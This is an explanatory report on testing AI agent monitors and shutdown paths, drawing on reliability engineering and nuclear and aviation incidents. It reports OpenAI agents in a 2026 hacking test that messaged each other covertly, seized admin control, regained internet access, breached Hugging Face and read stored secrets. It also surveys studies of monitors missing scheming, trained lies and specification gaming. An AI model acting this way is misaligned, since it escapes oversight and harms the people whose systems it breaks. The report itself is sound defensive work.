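Test results for a monitor can also become outdated when the company gives its agents a new model or new tools, because the demands on the monitor change. This can happen overnight, even if nobody has changed the monitor, whereas propellant can take a decade to degrade.

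Copies of a monitor differ if someone installs them differently. One server may be running last month's version, or may cut off long transcripts before the monitor reads them. A program can easily compare every installation with the approved one, so the company doesn't need sampling to find such errors.

### Evidence from construction

Engineers also gather evidence while they build a mechanism. They start with hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm, and repeat it as the design changes because safeguards introduce hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but may itself fail. Suppose the invented company adds a fixed trigger that stops any agent from sending an unapproved delete command to the backup store. Hazard analysis might reveal that an agent could still destroy the backups by shortening their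 retention period.

Reviewers who did not write the trigger then check its requirements and code. Configuration control, which means recording every version of every part, lets the company confirm that the trigger in use is the one the reviewers checked. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which is realistic for a simple rule. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that existing methods can automatically generate a provably correct monitor from a formal statement of the requirement. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the engineers left expiry periods out of the specification, the proof would not protect the backups from an agent that changed those periods.

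Errors in requirements can cause serious failures. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge, but the one that did could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device issued low-fuel warnings, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored them unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this rule was meant to avoid false alarms. They trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements of several components.

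It is hard to derive a failure probability from evidence of good process. Littlewood and Rushby accept that some methods eliminate whole classes of fault and that others, such as testing, make software more reliable. But they think engineers usually know very little about the average size of the improvement, and generally nothing about its size in a particular system. If the company shows that it reviewed its trigger thoroughly, an assessor has reason to expect fewer faults but still cannot derive a failure probability such as 0.01.

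The best evidence for relying on process comes from aviation. Software developed to the stricter levels of DO-178B, the guidelines for certifying aircraft software, can be used for functions that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Rushby think experience has justified this trust. But aircraft makers also have experienced engineers and decades of lessons from earlier incidents, so we can't tell from a good safety record how much the guidelines contributed. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes basing confidence in a new system on the operating experience of similar earlier ones. The invented company could do this only after several of its triggers had been in use for years.

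### The possibly perfect channel

Process evidence can support a stronger claim about a mechanism that is simple enough to have no faults. At Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that every line was correct. The hard-wired secondary system is much simpler, so engineers might credibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where a perfect system is one that never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it is used.

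Suppose a complex channel A fails on a random demand with probability pA, and a simple channel B has probability pB of being imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if A fails on that demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most

pA × pB

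The probability that A fails on a particular demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand, and learning that it has one does not make A more likely to fail. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels that each fail occasionally would usually be wrong, because demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other.

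In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels, which gives a bound of

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates. With C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002. Half of this comes from C, so even unlimited further work on the two channels could at most halve the total. The value of PB is also uncertain, because assessors have no experience of estimating probabilities of imperfection.

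The same reasoning applies when a simple monitor watches a complex system. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × PB, where F is the rate at which the complex system fails and M covers failures of parts that the two share, such as a sensor. The invented company's agents cause ten demands a year. If a fixed trigger covered every kind of danger and had a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound would be 0.1 unstopped episodes a year plus M. Ignoring M, this equals the company's limit of one every ten years. But this figure averages over a perfect trigger, which would stop every episode, and a faulty one, which might let through all ten every year.

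A real trigger would not cover every kind of danger. Suppose the company combines the delete rule with a learned monitor that misses 5% of dangerous transcripts, and assigns a 2% probability to the rule containing a fault. For demands that the rule covers, the bound is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, well within the limit of 0.01. If the rule covers 80% of demands, only the learned monitor covers the other 20%. Ignoring common causes and the shutdown path, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108, slightly over the limit. More than nine-tenths of this comes from demands outside the rule, so further proofs about the rule would barely reduce it.

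Littlewood and Rushby likewise separate the quality of a rule from the quality of the program that applies it. How well a rule matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so it has to count as reliability and cannot be part of a claim of perfection. In 1997, a monitoring system on an Airbus A300 worked exactly as specified but rejected accurate data showing that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. It treated the data as implausible and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls.

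A learned monitor cannot take the place of channel B. A single miss in testing proves that it is imperfect, so pB is 1 and the product is pA. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may contain faults as long as they hardly ever cause a failure. A monitor that misses 1 dangerous transcript in 20 fails far too often to count as quasi-perfect either.

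### Predicting future use from a clean record

Confidence that a mechanism has no faults also makes its operating record more informative. Let p be the probability that it is free of faults, and q the probability that it fails on a demand if it does have faults. Rushby gives the chance of getting through n demands without a failure as

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

This never falls below p, however large n becomes. Nobody knows q, so conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely at City University London, makes the least favourable possible assumption about it. One can then calculate a minimum chance of future success from only p and the number of demands already handled without a failure.

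Suppose the invented company's mechanism handles all ten demands in its first year, and management asks about the 90 expected over the next nine years. If p is 0.9, the least favourable value of q is about 1 in 40. A mechanism with that failure rate would probably survive the first ten demands but fail at least once in the next 90. The results for several values of p are:

| Initial probability that the mechanism has no faults | Minimum chance of nine more years without a failure |
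| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer with no prior opinion would put the chance at 10%. That is higher than the last two figures because the observer averages over possible failure rates instead of assuming the worst one.

Most of the 93% comes from the initial confidence, since the minimum was already 90% before the mechanism had faced any demands. The clean record raises the minimum by more when the prediction covers a shorter period. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which engineers predict only the first year or so of use and then base the next prediction on how that year went. With p = 0.9, one year without a failure gives at least a 97% chance of a second, and ten such years give over a 99% chance of an eleventh. These figures hold only if the company notices every failure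 and the demands stay much the same.

The method is only as good as the initial confidence, which the company has to justify before the mechanism enters service. It can do this for the delete rule because engineers can write down the requirement in a sentence or two, read all the code, and prove that the code meets the requirement. An assessor might reasonably be 90% confident that such a program applies its rule without fault, although that figure would still be a judgement and would cover only the demands within the rule.

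A learned monitor offers much less to inspect because nobody can read the rule it follows. Rushby notes that machine learning also lacks the explicit requirements and visible design that justify confidence that a system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such systems may be ineligible for conservative Bayesian inference. If the company has already seen its monitor miss a dangerous transcript, p is 0 and the method provides no guarantee, however many years pass without an incident.

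### Checks that still help a learned monitor

Ordinary quality assurance can still catch mistakes that would make a monitor's test results worthless. Takata's plea agreement required controls on the company's own test data, and several of them would suit a company that tests AI monitors:

- Takata had to keep its test data for at least five years in a form that nobody could alter, and regularly compare what it sent customers with the original records. An AI company can likewise save the result of every test run before anyone summarises it, including runs that it later decides not to count.
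- The parts that Takata tested had to be typical of the assembly line, not specially made to do well. A monitor should therefore face its tests with the same threshold, time limit and maximum transcript length as in daily use. Results from a slower and more expensive configuration would be misleading.
- The executives responsible for Takata's data had to have some autonomy from management and the authority to report directly to independent bodies such as internal audit or the board. For a monitor, people outside the development team should write the test cases, keep them from the developers and report the results to someone who doesn't need the product to launch on time.

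Learned systems also need a record of data provenance, which shows where each training and test transcript came from and who labelled it as dangerous or harmless. The company can use this record to remove test transcripts that also appear in the training data, because leaving them in would make the miss rate look lower than it is.

The company should record the monitor's weights, instructions, threshold and the software that prepares its transcripts together as one version, because a change to any of them can change what the monitor flags. Each test result should be attached to the exact version tested. If the monitor runs on another company's model, the contract should rule out unannounced updates.

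Rushby also suggests using a second learned system to check whether each new input resembles the training data, though he had no evidence that this would work. A company could use the same idea to identify transcripts unlike any in its tests and send some of them to a human reviewer. This might reveal a kind of task or tool that the tests do not cover. It would be less useful against an agent that destroys backups with commands the company's agents use for routine housekeeping, because the transcript would look familiar.

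## Exercising the shutdown path

A stop order works the same way whether an agent is deleting the company's real backups or a folder of worthless files. The company can therefore test the shutdown path without any dangerous behaviour. It can insert an artificial flag just after the monitor and check whether the agent stops. It can also stage a harmless event that the monitor should flag, which tests whether the logs arrive and whether the monitor's flags reach anyone.

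A shutdown path needs regular testing because it can break without anyone noticing. The password that lets it stop agents may expire, or its alerts may go to somebody who has changed jobs. The agents carry on working normally, so the fault stays hidden until the path is next needed. Engineers look for hidden faults with proof tests, which periodically exercise a mechanism that otherwise lies idle.

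### The proof-test formula

Suppose hidden failures arise at a constant rate of λ a year, and a test every T years finds all of them, so that engineers can repair the path at once. Straight after a test, the path works. Just before the next test, the chance that it has broken is about λ × T, provided this is small. The chance rises steadily in between, so a demand at a random time finds the path broken with an average probability of

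λ × T / 2

If the invented company's shutdown path has 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one in 50 years, and the company tests it every month, the probability that a hidden failure has disabled the path when it is needed is about 0.0008. That is less than a tenth of the 0.01 that the company allows for the whole mechanism.

A monthly test will usually leave something out, because a test that stopped every agent would be too disruptive to run so often. Let c be the share of hidden failures that the frequent test reveals, T1 the time between frequent tests, and T2 the time between the full tests that reveal the rest. The average probability is then

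c × λ × T1 / 2 + (1 − c) × λ × T2 / 2

Suppose the monthly test reveals 60% of hidden failures and the company goes two years without a full test. The failures within the monthly test's reach contribute 0.6 × 0.02 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.0005. The others contribute 0.4 × 0.02 × 2 / 2 = 0.008. The total is 0.0085, which uses up most of the company's allowance before the monitor has missed a single transcript. Testing more often barely helps, but testing more thoroughly does:

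| Schedule | From failures the frequent test reveals | From all other failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly test revealing 60%, full test every two years | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.0085 |
| Weekly test revealing 60%, full test every two years | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.0081 |
| Monthly test revealing 90%, full test every two years | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.0028 |
| Monthly test revealing 60%, full test every six months | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |

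The failure rate of 0.02 a year may be optimistic for software, which tends to break when somebody changes it rather than wearing out slowly like metal parts. A company that updates its systems every day might break its shutdown path once a year. Even with complete monthly tests, the failure probability would then be 0.04, four times the limit for the whole mechanism. Complete daily tests would reduce it to 0.0014. Such a company should automate the test and also run it after every change to the software or permissions that the path relies on.

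Failures would also come in clusters, which the average of 0.0085 does not show. In the example, a fault that the monthly test cannot reveal occurs only about once in 125 years, but then lasts for a year on average, during which the company faces about ten demands. If someone notices the first time a stop order has no effect, the company suffers one unstopped episode instead of about ten. So after every real stop order, someone should confirm that the order itself stopped the agent.

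### Moving a valve part of the way

Refineries and chemical plants face the same choice between frequent and thorough tests. Their emergency shutdown valves stay open for years but have to close when something goes wrong. Closing a valve completely would test it properly but halt production. Operators therefore use partial stroke testing, in which they close the valve perhaps a tenth of the way and then reopen it.

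A successful partial stroke shows that the valve has not seized and that the signal reaches the device that moves it. The plant still needs an occasional full closure, because a partial stroke cannot test whether the valve closes fully or seals against the pressure in the pipe. In the formula, c is the share of dangerous faults that the partial stroke would reveal.

The main drawback is that the valve may keep moving and shut the plant down by accident. Many operators leave the testing equipment unused for this reason. A mechanical stop can keep the valve from moving too far, but it also keeps the valve from closing if a real emergency occurs during the test.

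The company could do something similar by pausing one agent for a second and letting it resume. This would show that the command reaches the agent and that the path still has permission to send it, but not that the path can stop 500 agents at once. The company could also build a test mode that goes through every step except the last. But as with the mechanical stop, someone could forget to switch the test mode off, and the next real stop order would then appear to succeed but do nothing.

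### Salem, February 1983

At the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey, two circuit breakers carried the power that held the control rods above the core. Opening either breaker would drop the rods and shut down the reactor. Each breaker had two release mechanisms. The automatic protection system used only one, the undervoltage trip, which should open the breaker when the trip loses power. The operators' manual shutdown switch also activated the second, the shunt trip.

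The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* analyses a start-up on 22 February. With the reactor at 20% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, explains that an electrical fault had set off many alarms and that the operators had begun to assess the plant before the automatic signal came, so they were not reacting to the failed breakers. By coincidence, their assessment took almost exactly as long as the plant took to reach the point of automatic shutdown. One operator also pulled the handle off the manual switch and had to put it back before he could use the switch.

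Because the reactor had shut down, the first investigation looked into why the operators had acted by hand and missed the breakers' failure. The station restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12% power, the signal came again and both breakers stayed closed. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators intervened, and they took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. The next day, questions from the regulator's inspectors led the owner to re-examine the computer printout from 22 February, which had recorded the earlier failure.

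*Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes this as the first time that a US commercial reactor failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. The low power and the quick manual shutdowns prevented any damage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the regulator fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

The station exercised its breakers every week through the shunt trip, but the automatic signal used the undervoltage trip, which the station tested only once every two months on each breaker. Dircks concluded that the periodic tests had been ineffective at detecting this kind of failure. More frequent tests might not have been enough, because both breakers had opened correctly in real shutdowns on 20 February, two days before they first failed together. The proof-test formula assumes that a broken part stays broken until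 a test finds it, but a worn, poorly lubricated latch like those at Salem can release one day and stick the next.

The regulator therefore asked for measurements as well as a pass-or-fail result. The station had to measure the force needed to open each breaker and compare the opening time with earlier results, so that engineers could see a breaker deteriorate before it stuck. A company can do the same with its agents by recording how long every stop takes. If the time rises from 5 seconds to 15, something has changed, even though both times meet a 30-second limit.

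*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier cases in which one breaker of a pair had failed. At Salem's second reactor on 6 January, one breaker failed but the other opened and shut the reactor down. Whenever two mechanisms can each do the job, the success of one can hide the failure of the other. After the events at Salem, engineers also connected the automatic signal to the shunt trip, which made the system safer but made it more important to test each trip separately. Likewise, if a company stops an agent by both ending its process and cancelling its passwords, a drill that uses both methods will succeed even if one has been broken for months.

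Assuming that two such methods fail independently can also lead to testing them too rarely. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, calculated how often the station would have to test its breakers to keep the probability of failure at 0.00003. The answer was every six days if he treated the pair as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, but every 35 days if he treated the breakers as independent. (For two independent parts tested together, the average probability that both are broken is λ² × T² / 3, where λ is the failure rate of each part and T is the time between tests.) He noted that the longer interval ignored causes that could affect both breakers, and at Salem the two had just failed together.

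### Three alerts at OpenAI

At Salem, the equipment did not carry out the order to shut down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts about its agents' activity in a test of the models' hacking skills, but the people who received the first alert did not order a stop. The activity behind the alerts led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the company's research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were exchanging messages through a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed similar messages and unauthorised internet access a month earlier.

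The activity continued until the shared service stopped working late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Responders had found the messages between agents on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the messages' significance. Work on the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

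The alert that finally led to a stop came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

As a demand on the whole mechanism, 27 June was a failure that lasted 22 days, even though the monitoring tools raised an alert. The staff's decision is understandable, since agents that are supposed to practise hacking will often do things that look like hacking, but activity in such a setting can still be harmful. The restart on 7 July was also part of the failure, as was the restart at Salem, where operators restarted the reactor without knowing that its breakers had failed. A drill should therefore include the decision to restart, and check that the person who makes it has seen what the first responders found.

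OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads its models' reasoning and actions flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August 2026, the company was still building a system to terminate a test automatically if nobody responded, and tools to halt all runs of a given type across the company.

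The most valuable part of the new rule is probably that someone would have to make the case for continuing, rather than for stopping as on 27 June. The rule may still allow the same mistake, because responders could class a real network scan as a false alarm on the grounds that it came from a hacking test. The time limits also allow a total of an hour between detecting a problem and pausing. The invented company has only 30 seconds to save its backups, so it needs a trigger that acts before any review.

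OpenAI now believes that its newer monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but only a drill can show how they would have responded. The company is also adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its controls work. These would serve as drills of the shutdown path if each test ran from a planted event through to stopping an agent.

### A drill with a planted event

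The invented company can set up a decoy backup store on a production server, with worthless files but the same permissions and logging as real backups. A short script stands in for a misbehaving agent. It runs under an ordinary agent's account, uses the same tools and starts to delete the decoys, although the instructions on record do not mention backups. The monitor should flag this, the trigger should issue a stop command, and the deletions should end within 30 seconds. For safety, the script can reach only the decoy store and ends by itself after two minutes.

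The testers should record the time of every step. In an invented drill, the results might look like this:

| Event | Seconds after the first deletion |
| --- | --- |
| The log of the deletion reaches the monitor | 4 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 10 |
| The trigger sends the stop order | 11 |
| The server confirms the order | 14 |
| The script deletes its last file | 23 |

The shutdown took 23 seconds, measured to when the damage ended, although a control panel would probably have shown the agent as stopped after 14. The other times show which steps could be faster. Here, the longest delay comes after the server has confirmed the order, perhaps because the script had already sent a batch of delete commands to the store. The company should also look at its slowest drills, not only the average. If one drill in 20 takes longer than 30 seconds, the mechanism fails on 5% of demands, five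 times the limit.

If 299 drills all succeed, they would support the shutdown path's target failure probability of 0.01 at 95% confidence. At one drill a day, this would take about ten months. Running all 299 in an afternoon would provide much weaker evidence, because they would all use the same software version and passwords and couldn't reveal a fault that appears next month. The planted deletion is deliberately obvious so that a failed drill points to a fault in the path. The drills therefore can't measure the monitor's miss rate, since a real agent might be much harder to catch.

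If a person has to approve the stop, the drill should include that person. After the failures at Salem, the station gave 56 licensed staff about three hours of training and a written exam. Dircks reports that staff had to list the seven steps for shutting down the reactor by hand, and that only one of five exam papers checked at random listed them without error. The operators had not practised the steps, so the regulator required them to walk through the procedure in the control room until they could do it.

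A company should have its reviewers practise issuing real stop orders, including at night and at weekends. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised deciding before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A drill at three in the morning will show whether the person who can stop the agent answers the phone and still has a working password.

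Reviewers should learn that an alert was a drill only after they have ordered the stop, because they would probably act faster than usual if they knew beforehand. If they can look up whether a drill is under way, some will check that first and lose time in a real emergency. Frequent drills may also lead staff to assume that the next alert is another drill, much as staff at OpenAI attributed an alert to the test that had caused it. The rule must therefore be that people stop the agent even if they suspect a drill.

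### What keeps running after a stop

The NCSC returned to the subject on 20 August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the new advice as interim, to be replaced by formal guidance. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. An opinion article in Gulf News reports the NCSC's warning that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

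An agent is usually spread over several machines. One program keeps track of the task, a model on another server chooses the next step, and tools carry out the actions in other services. Ending the first program prevents new instructions but does not recall those already sent. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff have to find out whether it has gone through. The agent may also have scheduled a job for later, started other agents or created a new account.

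After OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs, they had to deal with many such remnants. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of programs that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models involved was shut down. They then found another version of the model still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

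The company can plant remnants to test whether the shutdown removes them. Before it deletes anything, the script in the drill can start a second process, schedule a job that creates an empty file ten minutes later, and place a harmless request in another service's queue. The drill should continue after the control panel turns green, so that testers can check for these remnants and try the script's password again. If the empty file appears after the stop, the stop was incomplete.

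A shutdown path has to work even when the agent ignores it, so an instruction telling the agent to stop in certain circumstances does not count as one. DIGIT reports that the NCSC recommends such instructions but warns against relying on them alone. DIGIT also reports that long-running agents may lose important constraints when software compresses the record of their earlier work.

### What drills cost

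A proof test can make a safety mechanism less reliable. After the failures at Salem, the plant's owner proposed exercising the shunt trips every week, but Houston warned that this might be counterproductive. Staff might fail to restore the system to normal after a test. During each test, both of the breakers in service would also depend on the same part of the protection system, so a single fault could prevent an automatic shutdown. He suggested testing every 30 days instead. Frequent operation had also probably helped to wear out the breakers' latches, a problem that software does not share.

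The same trade-off applies to agents if a test takes the shutdown path out of service. If each test does so for an hour, monthly tests disable the path for 12 hours a year, which adds 0.0014 to the probability of failure on demand. This is more than the 0.0005 from the hidden failures that those tests can reveal. Weekly tests would reduce the contribution from hidden failures to 0.0001 but raise the contribution from testing to 0.006. If each test takes the path out of service for a time D, the total is smallest when the interval between tests is √(2 × D / λ), where λ is the rate of only those failures that the test can reveal. In this example, the interval is about 50 days. It is better to design the drill so that the path stays in service, as the decoy store does, because the company can then run it every day.

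Drills can also stop the wrong agent. The company already accepts up to 10,000 false stops a year, so a few more during drills would hardly matter. Accidentally stopping every agent would be more serious. The company could prevent this by giving the drill software no access to the command that stops all agents, but then a fault in that command would go undetected until the next full test.

Stopping all the agents on purpose is less disruptive than it sounds. At 10 million transcripts a year, the company starts about 1,140 runs an hour, so a half-hour stop delays about 570 new runs and interrupts those already in progress. In the earlier example, doing this every six months instead of every two years would reduce the probability of failure from 0.0085 to 0.0025. With ten demands a year, that prevents about one unstopped episode every 17 years. This benefit seems to justify the delay, but interrupting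 work could do more harm than delaying it. The company can start with one group of agents whose work is easy to resume, repair whatever the stop damages, and include more agents each time. It will eventually have to stop all of them at a busy hour, because a real emergency may require that.

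## Testing the monitor on stand-ins for dangerous behaviour

Drills with planted deletions test the shutdown path but cannot measure the monitor's miss rate. Measuring that requires transcripts of dangerous behaviour, but the company has hardly any real ones, so it has to use stand-ins. Makers of jet engines have a similar problem when they test for bird strikes.

### What a test chicken represents

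Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new engine, engineers mount it on an outdoor stand, run it at maximum climbing speed and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a compressed-air cannon. The bird can be of any species, so a cheap chicken will do. The engine fails if it breaks apart, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its housing or cannot be shut down afterwards. In two further tests, they fire a volley of eight medium-sized birds and another of sixteen small ones. After each volley, the engine must keep at least three-quarters of its power and run for another five minutes.

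Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, asks what passing these tests implies for engines in service. The tests use chickens as stand-ins for ducks and gulls of similar weight. The rules specify the bird's weight but not its species, and birds of the same weight differ in shape and density. After an engine swallowed a cormorant in 2004, American Airlines attributed the extensive damage to cormorants being chunkier and meatier than other birds. This explanation has some support, because engineers have found that small changes in a bird's volume or density can affect how well an engine withstands it. The volleys are also much smaller than some real flocks. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. No test fires several large birds at once, although geese fly in flocks.

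Downer thinks all technological tests have this weakness, because engineers must simplify the world to control it. He concludes that nobody can really know a complex machine before long experience with it. Aviation has that experience because aircraft engines routinely suck in birds, and when a strike causes unexpected damage, engineers can see where the test birds were poor stand-ins. The invented company has hardly any such experience with dangerous agents, so it has to justify its stand-ins mainly by argument.

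### Four kinds of stand-in

The company can have a model write an entire transcript of dangerous behaviour, collect minor misbehaviour from its own agents, provoke an agent into misbehaving in a test environment, or train a model to misbehave.

| Stand-in | What it keeps from real use | What it changes | Likely error in the measured miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written transcript | The dangerous action, which the company can choose exactly | Length, style and tool results, because no agent did the work | Too low |
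| Minor misbehaviour in ordinary use | The agent, its tools and its tasks | The stakes, and the agent's reasons to hide what it does | Could be either |
| Behaviour elicited in a test environment | The agent, and tools that respond to its actions | The reason for misbehaving, and the surroundings | Too low if the agent had instructions to misbehave |
| Model trained to misbehave | The absence of any instruction to misbehave | The agent itself, and how it acquired the behaviour | Could be either |

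Transcripts written for a test are easy to produce, and it is clear which ones are dangerous, but they can differ a lot from real runs and from each other. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses two sets of them to study monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own ends. Transcripts in one set have a median length of about 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and one tool call per message. In the other, the median length is about 21,800 tokens, with 2.6 tool calls per message, and the scheming is more often spread over several steps. Records of agents working in functioning test environments varied more in length than either set, from very short to very long. A test can also go wrong if the company writes the dangerous transcripts but takes the harmless ones from real agents, because the monitor might tell them apart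 by their style, which it could not do in real use.

One stand-in is minor misbehaviour by a real agent doing real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes an OpenAI model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Little was at stake, and the model may not have planned to mislead anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to change what an opponent believes. They warn that the two kinds of deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. This suggests that tests on minor misbehaviour overstate how well a monitor would catch serious misbehaviour. But a small lapse may leave fewer traces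 than the deletion of a whole archive, in which case the monitor would do better on the serious case.

In a test environment, the company can give an agent a reason to do something dangerous and watch what it does. The simplest way is to tell the agent to do it, but this can make the behaviour too easy to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) evaluates a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and judges whether a nudge in the prompt influenced its answer. In three of the settings, the detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher when the prompt explicitly told the model to act on the nudge. Likewise, an agent told to delete the backups may mention that instruction in its reasoning, giving the monitor a clue it would not have if the agent were acting on its own initiative. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a model playing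 a deceptive character in a fictional scenario is really trying to deceive anyone.

A model can be trained to misbehave without an instruction in its prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal something. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested four lie detectors, three of which rely on signals other than the model's written reasoning, such as its internal activity. On models prompted to lie, those three had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models, the range fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Detecting lies is a different task from monitoring for dangerous actions, but a company that tested these three detectors only on prompted lies would have greatly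 overestimated how well they work on the trained models.

The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues attribute this score partly to their method, because they had confirmed each hidden belief by finding it in the model's reasoning, where the judge could find it too. They had good reason to check, because their survey of seven families of earlier models trained to deceive found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Such a model may have learned to give false answers by reflex, so a monitor that misses it could still catch an agent that reasons its way to sabotage.

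### What AutoMonitor-Bench measured

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, from January 2026, tests 22 AI models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless response to the same request, such as an insecure and a secure solution to a programming problem. Because both responses deal with the same subject, a monitor cannot do well just by flagging suspicious topics. The benchmark uses existing written examples and misbehaviour that the researchers elicited with misleading prompts.

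The pairs fall into three categories. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In cases of sycophancy and bias, a model gives way to a hint, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had answered correctly without the hint. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to appear successful, for example by slipping instructions to an automated reviewer into the notes it reads. Two experts had to agree that a response was specification gaming.

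Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. When the prompt asked only whether a response contained misbehaviour, four of the models produced these results:

| Monitor | Missed safety and permission violations | Missed sycophancy and bias | Missed specification gaming | False alarms, all categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
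| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |

Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, and changing the prompt often produced the same trade-off. When Gemini 2.5 Flash also had to quote evidence for its verdict, its overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

None of these monitors comes close to meeting the invented company's requirements. A false alarm rate of 36% would mean 3.6 million flags a year, against a limit of 10,000. The benchmark probably overstates this problem, since its harmless responses often follow prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, and everyday transcripts should be easier to recognise as harmless. The researchers also mainly tested cheap models, and a better one might miss less. The company will soon learn its own false alarm rate from real traffic, but not whether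 the benchmark's miss rates apply to its agents.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. Training on examples of insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code in the test from 59% to zero, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all the categories together still left the miss rate for specification gaming at 70%. A monitor can therefore catch every case of one stand-in and miss most cases of another, even when both involve misbehaviour in code.

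*AutoMonitor-Bench* openly prioritises verifiability over naturalness. In ordinary use, it is often unclear whether a model has exploited a loophole or made a mistake, so the researchers kept only tasks for which they could construct a clear contrast. This makes the labels trustworthy but leaves out ambiguous cases that a real monitor would have to judge, so the benchmark's miss rates may be lower than they would be in practice.

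### Short tests and long transcripts

Most items in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are between tens and several thousand tokens long, but real agents can produce far longer transcripts. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run by a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, any one of which might be the dangerous one.

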